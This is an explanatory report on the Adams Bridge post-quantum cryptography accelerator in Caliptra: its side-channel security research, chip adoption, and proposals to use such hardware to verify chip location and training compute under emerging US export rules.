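Adams Bridge is the accelerator that performs Caliptra's quantum-resistant cryptography. Even if its code is correct, an attacker may be able to learn a key by measuring the chip's power use, so reading the code is not enough to judge its security.

Adams Bridge computes ML-DSA signatures and, since Caliptra 2.1, performs ML-KEM key exchange. It supports only the strongest version of each, ML-DSA-87 and ML-KEM-1024. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge ML-KEM Hardware Specification* attributes the choice of ML-KEM-1024 to US rules for national security systems, which permit nothing weaker. ICMC's *Adams Bridge ML-KEM Integration for Post-Quantum OCP LOCK in Caliptra* explains that Caliptra uses the key exchange for self-encrypting drives, so that a data center can erase a drive's key instead of shredding the drive.

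The accelerator is fast. Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026), in *Adams Bridge Accelerator*, report that at 600 MHz it generates an ML-DSA key in 26 microseconds, signs in 61 and verifies in 31. The three ML-KEM operations take 11, 14 and 20 microseconds. The signing figure appears to be a best case. ML-DSA discards a candidate signature and starts again if it might reveal something about the key, and only about 26% of attempts succeed. Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, gives an average of 139,150 clock cycles per signature, which works out at

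$$\frac{139{,}150}{600{,}000{,}000} \approx 232 \text{ microseconds.}$$

That is still quick enough for a chip that signs an occasional report.

Adams Bridge hides its keys with masking, which splits a secret number into two random-looking parts and computes on each separately, and shuffling, which varies the order of operations. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, a slide deck by Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, puts the overhead of masking at six times the area and 37% more time for signing. Adams Bridge therefore masks only some steps and relies on shuffling for many of the rest.

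The designers, who work at Microsoft, tested the masked steps on a reprogrammable chip loaded with the design. They recorded power traces, each showing power use during one operation. Group A used the same input every time and group B used random inputs. At each moment they compared the groups with

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a group's average power, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ its number of traces. A value beyond 4.5 in either direction suggests that power use depends on the data. The results stayed within that limit for up to one million traces. This is good evidence against a large leak in the steps they tested. It can't rule out a small one, since $t$ grows with the square root of the number of traces and an attacker may collect more.

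In January 2025, independent researchers Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* that they had recovered parts of a secret key from an early version of Adams Bridge, using 10,000 power traces. That version had no masking or shuffling, so the result mainly shows why Adams Bridge needed them. (This is Merve Karabulut of Florida Atlantic University, not Emre Karabulut of Microsoft.)

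Four months later, Saarinen simulated a protected version and found $t$ values as high as 185. The largest appeared as the accelerator loaded the secret key, a step the designers had not masked. A simulation has none of the electrical noise of a real chip, and Saarinen cautioned that direct exploitation "may be tricky" because the hardware handles so many bits at once. He also reported a gap in the instructions for checking signatures that could have led firmware to accept an invalid signature. Caliptra's security team agreed to document the required check, which its programmers had already added to the firmware. Both studies covered the first release of Adams Bridge, as *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) points out, and Caliptra 2.1 contains a later release.

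For that later release, Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, used software to check whether the two parts of a masked secret ever meet. Their tool flagged 24 of the 27 modules it could finish analyzing. A flag is only a reason to look closer. In one module, they examined 363 flagged wires, proved 198 safe and left 165 as possible leaks. Iskander and Kirah quote the designers' reply that such tools are "overly pessimistic". The designers also acknowledged that they claim no formal proof of the masking.

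*Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), by the same pair, questioned the unmasked steps. The shuffling allows only 64 orders per layer of the calculation. Under assumptions that favor the defense, they estimated that an attacker would face about $2^{61}$ possibilities for ML-DSA, compared with the $2^{88}$ that the designers' reasoning implies. Even $2^{61}$ is enormous, and they recovered no key. In the paper's third version, they withdrew several earlier claims and reported that a simulated round that had seemed to pass the leakage test failed it, with a $t$ of 13.18. But the measurement included an unmasked step, so it doesn't directly contradict the designers' result.

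On this evidence, Adams Bridge looks reasonably safe against a thief with an hour in the server room, but it's harder to be confident that it's safe against an owner who can measure the same chip for months. A verifier can reduce the risk by checking both the ML-DSA and elliptic-curve signatures, since a forger would then need both keys.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, reported that the companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It named no algorithms, but said that the newer US post-quantum standards, which Adams Bridge implements, are not affected. If elliptic-curve cryptography is among the weakened methods, Caliptra 1.x would be more exposed than later versions, because its identity certificates rely on it alone.

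### Which chips contain Caliptra

There is little public evidence of Caliptra's adoption, and most of it consists of commitments. The four founders have backed the project since 2022. AMD went further in October 2024, when it published a blog post about integrating Caliptra into its product lineup. Saarinen cited that post when announcing his talk.

Announced integrations are harder to find. In an undated note, the market research firm ABI Research reported that no vendor had yet announced an individual product line with Caliptra. It called Marvell and Nuvoton "implied adopters" and expected the pace to pick up in 2026. One named chip family is the AST2700 from ASPEED, a leading maker of controllers that manage servers remotely. In 2024, ASPEED's engineers submitted code to U-Boot, an open-source program for starting computers, to use the Caliptra block in those chips. The AST2700 chips manage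 servers but don't run AI models.

MacDonald and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that open-source roots of trust, including Caliptra, were shipping in production. They named a product that uses OpenTitan but none that uses Caliptra. Some Caliptra chips may well be in service without publicity, since Google and Microsoft design chips for their own data centers and have little need to advertise them. Outsiders still can't tell from this how many AI chips contain Caliptra.

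No company appears to have named an AI accelerator that uses Caliptra for confidential-computing attestation. NVIDIA, one of Caliptra's founders, introduced this kind of attestation with its H100 accelerator and kept it in Blackwell, using a proprietary root of trust. NVIDIA installs a private key in each H100 during manufacture and publishes the reference values that customers need to check the chip's reports. AMD's established confidential-computing service runs on its EPYC server processors, where AMD's own security processor signs the reports.

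A customer can therefore get attestation from an AI chip today without Caliptra, through a broadly similar procedure. But outsiders can't inspect the root of trust behind that attestation the way NCC Group, Saarinen and the MJOLNIR researchers inspected Caliptra.

### The comparison with OpenTitan

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, now ships in Chromebooks sold to ordinary buyers. Google and several partners started the project in 2019 under lowRISC, a British nonprofit. Its main design, Earl Grey, is a complete security chip with its own processor. The chip's ROM checks the first piece of firmware against the chip maker's keys, and that firmware then checks the owner's code.

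Physical attacks get more attention in this part of the industry. Chips like OpenTitan typically aim for demanding certifications such as Common Criteria, according to Electronic Design's *Building an Efficient Side-Channel-Resilient Post-Quantum Root-of-Trust Design*, and their designers have to plan for side-channel attacks from the start. OpenTitan has bugs too, and maintainers confirmed all eight findings MJOLNIR left open there, five of them in the hardware code.

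OpenTitan was probably easier to get into products than Caliptra. A laptop maker can solder a finished security chip onto a board, whereas an accelerator company has to fit Caliptra into its own silicon and wait for the next generation of the chip. OpenTitan's success in Chromebooks is therefore only weak evidence that accelerator makers will adopt Caliptra. But a separate chip has the same limitation as Cerberus, since it cannot monitor what the processor executes.

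## Proposals to use Caliptra to verify AI computing

Cloud customers use attestation to learn which firmware a chip booted. People who work on compute governance also want to know where the chip is and what it has computed since booting. They have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI hardware that help verify or enforce compliance with rules about its use.

Two reports from January 2024 set out much of the agenda for these proposals. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that many AI chips already had much of what on-chip governance needs, but not in a form that would withstand a determined attacker. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND described two designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Under offline licensing,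 a chip runs only as long as its license allows and then needs a new one. A fixed set lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of chips, so a buyer can't combine many small groups into a supercomputer.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Aidan O'Gara and colleagues that drew on a workshop, calls for chips that support verifiable reports of the computing used for training and of the configuration and location of the cluster (the group of linked chips doing the work). It treats much of the engineering as an open question.

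The most detailed plan is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists possible uses including verifying a chip's rough location, limiting the computing that goes into a model, and refusing to run large computations without a valid license.

None of these proposals appears to be built around Caliptra, which is at most a possible component. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that existing security processors could meet a minimal version of their requirements. They point to open-source processors as an alternative to closed designs. Caliptra and OpenTitan are both open source.

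### Locating a chip

Proof of location is probably the easiest of these functions to build. A server at a known place sends the chip an attestation challenge and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if the reply arrives after $t$ seconds, the chip's distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2} \text{ km.}$$

A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometers of the server. An operator can delay the reply but can't speed it up much, so the test can show that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the test is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but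 not two data centers in the same city.

Caliptra could provide the signature and the certificates that link it to a particular chip. The signing time would make the result slightly less precise, since an ML-DSA signature takes 232 microseconds on average, which corresponds to about 23 kilometers.

NVIDIA already offers a location check on chips that have its proprietary root of trust. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether a GPU, NVIDIA's type of AI accelerator, is at an authorized site. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Governments that only want to know where chips are therefore don't need to wait for Caliptra.

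### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

Proving what a chip has computed is much harder. A flexHEG would do it with a guarantee processor, ideally open-source, between the AI chip and the outside world that can see the data and instructions going in and out. The processor would check this activity against a rule and sign a certificate with the result. An inspector could learn that a model took fewer than a given number of operations without seeing the exact number or the model itself.

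Owners could use the processor only to prove claims they choose. Its firmware could also enforce rules, and anyone from the owner to a group of states could have the power to change those rules. In one version, the processor blocks the chip unless it gets a firmware update about every three months.

Caliptra falls well short of the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne want. It has the open code and quantum-resistant signatures they call for, but the accelerator's data doesn't pass through it and its processor is small. They would like a guarantee processor powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. Caliptra would be better suited to checking the guarantee processor's firmware at startup and reporting its hash.

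The guarantee processor also needs a position where the operator can't feed it false data. Petrie and Aarne favor an interlock, a component on the only path by which data reaches the accelerator, and suggest building one into the network card, which a company other than the chipmaker could supply. The interlock would ideally encrypt the traffic between accelerators too. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring chips. At about 75 operations per byte, encrypting all of it would take

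$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3\%$$

as much computing as the chip itself can do.

A sealed enclosure would protect the accelerator and the guarantee processor from the owner. One design has a conductive mesh in its walls whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. If the enclosure is tamper-evident, tampering leaves a trace that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the secret keys when it detects tampering and can also destroy the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. Both kinds have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, which may require openings for air or coolant. Makers of cryptographic hardware have used such enclosures for decades, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current ones.

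### A cap on training compute

Suppose a rule limits any training run to $10^{25}$ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An operator trains on 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed on average. In 30 days the chips perform

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (30 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.04 \times 10^{25}$$

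operations. The run passes the cap late on the 29th day.

To detect this, each accelerator needs a meter, which is firmware that counts operations and signs the total. In subsystem mode, Caliptra can block an unapproved meter and attest that an approved one started, as long as the chip's ROM doesn't have the 2026 flaw that could hide a change.

But the count comes from a meter that someone still has to design. The designer must first decide what counts as an operation. Chips can do 4-bit arithmetic several times as fast as 16-bit, so how much computing a cap allows depends on whether 4-bit operations are given less weight. Someone must then approve the design and connect the meter to the accelerator so that it counts all the work. The meter might read a performance counter, where the accelerator tallies its own operations. If other firmware can reset that counter, the meter will sign a number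 that is too low. The total must also survive a loss of power, unlike Caliptra's own measurements.

Even a perfect meter covers only one chip. If the operator reported on only 5,000 of its 10,000 chips, the total would be $5.2 \times 10^{24}$, about half the cap, and every signature would still be valid, so the verifier has to know which chips belong to the cluster. In a flexHEG, the operator declares in advance which accelerators may exchange data, and the guarantee processors give decryption keys only to those. An inspector could also check the electricity bill. At 700 watts each, 10,000 chips use about 5 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days, and the operator would have to explain the half that the reported chips didn't use.

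Petrie and Aarne also describe a method, based on work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, that relies on auditors instead of a meter. The hardware stores hashes of the accelerator's memory at random moments. The developer later gives the auditors full copies that match those hashes, along with the code and data used to get the model from one copy to the next. Caliptra could sign the hashes, but as in passive mode, it would depend on another component to compute them correctly. The auditors would also see the model, which many developers would refuse to allow.

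### Four objections

The most serious difficulty is that the operator under inspection has the chips in its own building. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package, and an operator that extracted a chip's keys could sign false counts or answer location checks from another country. The flexHEG proposal relies on the enclosure here, and inspections would make it more effective. An operator gains little by altering one chip, so it would have to alter many. If it has altered 5% of them and an inspector examines 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is

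$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

This is a fairly good answer if inspectors can visit and recognize tampering. It is much weaker if the rule depends on stopping the chips immediately, because an operator that no longer minds getting caught could open all the enclosures at once.

A regulator also has no key of its own, since the vendor and the owner sign Caliptra's firmware. It hardly needs one for verification, because it can publish reference values for the meters it has approved and check reports against them, as a cloud customer does. But to stop an unapproved meter from running, it would need some control over what the chip accepts. It could demand the owner's signing key, which would put a government office in charge of approving routine security fixes. It could try to persuade Caliptra's founders to add a third signature. Or a legislature could forbid vendors from signing meter firmware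 that the regulator hasn't approved, which wouldn't require changing the chip.

To check that manufactured chips match the published code, Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips and comparing the images with the open design. A factory normally prints every chip of a model from the same set of masks, so a few samples would provide evidence about the rest. But Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that ordinary imaging doesn't reveal. Petrie and Aarne also propose running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. That would help against a single dishonest supplier, but it would be awkward to apply to Caliptra, which is part of the accelerator chip itself.

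Finally, operators already own many chips without the block. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would end between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Caliptra's design already exists, which shortens the wait, but a company that hasn't begun to integrate it still faces most of that time.

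Retrofitting servers would be faster. One candidate for replacement is the server's control module, a removable board that follows an OCP standard and holds the management controller. ASPEED's AST2700 management controller includes Caliptra, so Caliptra could reach AI servers this way before it reaches most accelerators. However, the module isn't on the main data path, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

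Policy analysis can establish who needs which key under a given rule, or whether a 20-mile error matters, but other questions require someone to build a prototype and pay people to attack it. These include how accurate a meter is on real training runs, how much it slows them down, how often an enclosure destroys a working chip by mistake, and how long a skilled team would need to break in. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power use from outside the accelerator, but nobody appears to have published a prototype that connects a meter to Caliptra.

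### NVIDIA and the dispute over mandates

In August 2025, NVIDIA opposed proposals to require kill switches in exported chips. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." because hackers could use them too. Chinese regulators had summoned NVIDIA days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, so it also had a commercial reason to be emphatic.

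NVIDIA's security argument is strong against operating licenses, because whoever issues the licenses can stop a chip by withholding one, and an attacker who took over the licensing system could perhaps stop thousands. It is much weaker against mechanisms that only report information, since a signed statement of a chip's location gives nobody the power to switch the chip off. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEGs to be fully open source so that buyers can look for backdoors. That deals with secrecy, but open code can still contain bugs that attackers can exploit, as Caliptra's has.

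NVIDIA's reporting tool, Fleet Intelligence, was opt-in at first, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explained, and NVIDIA said that it contained no kill switch. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg saw the new compliance program as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

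The chip industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had no written record of this, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Still, the company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, at least for location.

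### What US law requires

That bill, the Chip Security Act, was close to passing but was not yet law on December 5, 2026. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with a measure that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and another on chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3.

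The same day, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass all three measures by the end of the year.

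The House committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits, according to the bill text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could therefore choose audits and require nothing on the chip. Rehman objects that operators could move chips before a scheduled visit, and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. The bill also allows company attestations, according to Newsroom America, but "attestation" here appears to mean a company's own statement, which needn't involve cryptography.

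Export rules already in force rely on licenses and on sellers checking their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It also restricts exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Its summary does not mention any on-chip mechanism. The rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Petrie and colleagues had included the Diffusion Rule's security requirements for data centers in their sketch of how flexHEGs might come into use.

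On-chip checks would help with only part of this. McGuire describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company at the center of the smuggling allegations. Suppliers shipped it billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a license because on paper it was not Chinese. The hearings didn't establish how many of those chips went to China. Regular location reports could have helped answer that, but they wouldn't have revealed who controlled Megaspeed. They also can't detect a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Malaysia.

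The committee's version of the Chip Security Act also limits the Commerce Department to techniques feasible on the day the act becomes law. If the final text keeps that condition and the one-year deadline, chipmakers will probably comply through audits or software such as Fleet Intelligence, because a new hardware block could take up to four years to reach all the leading chips.
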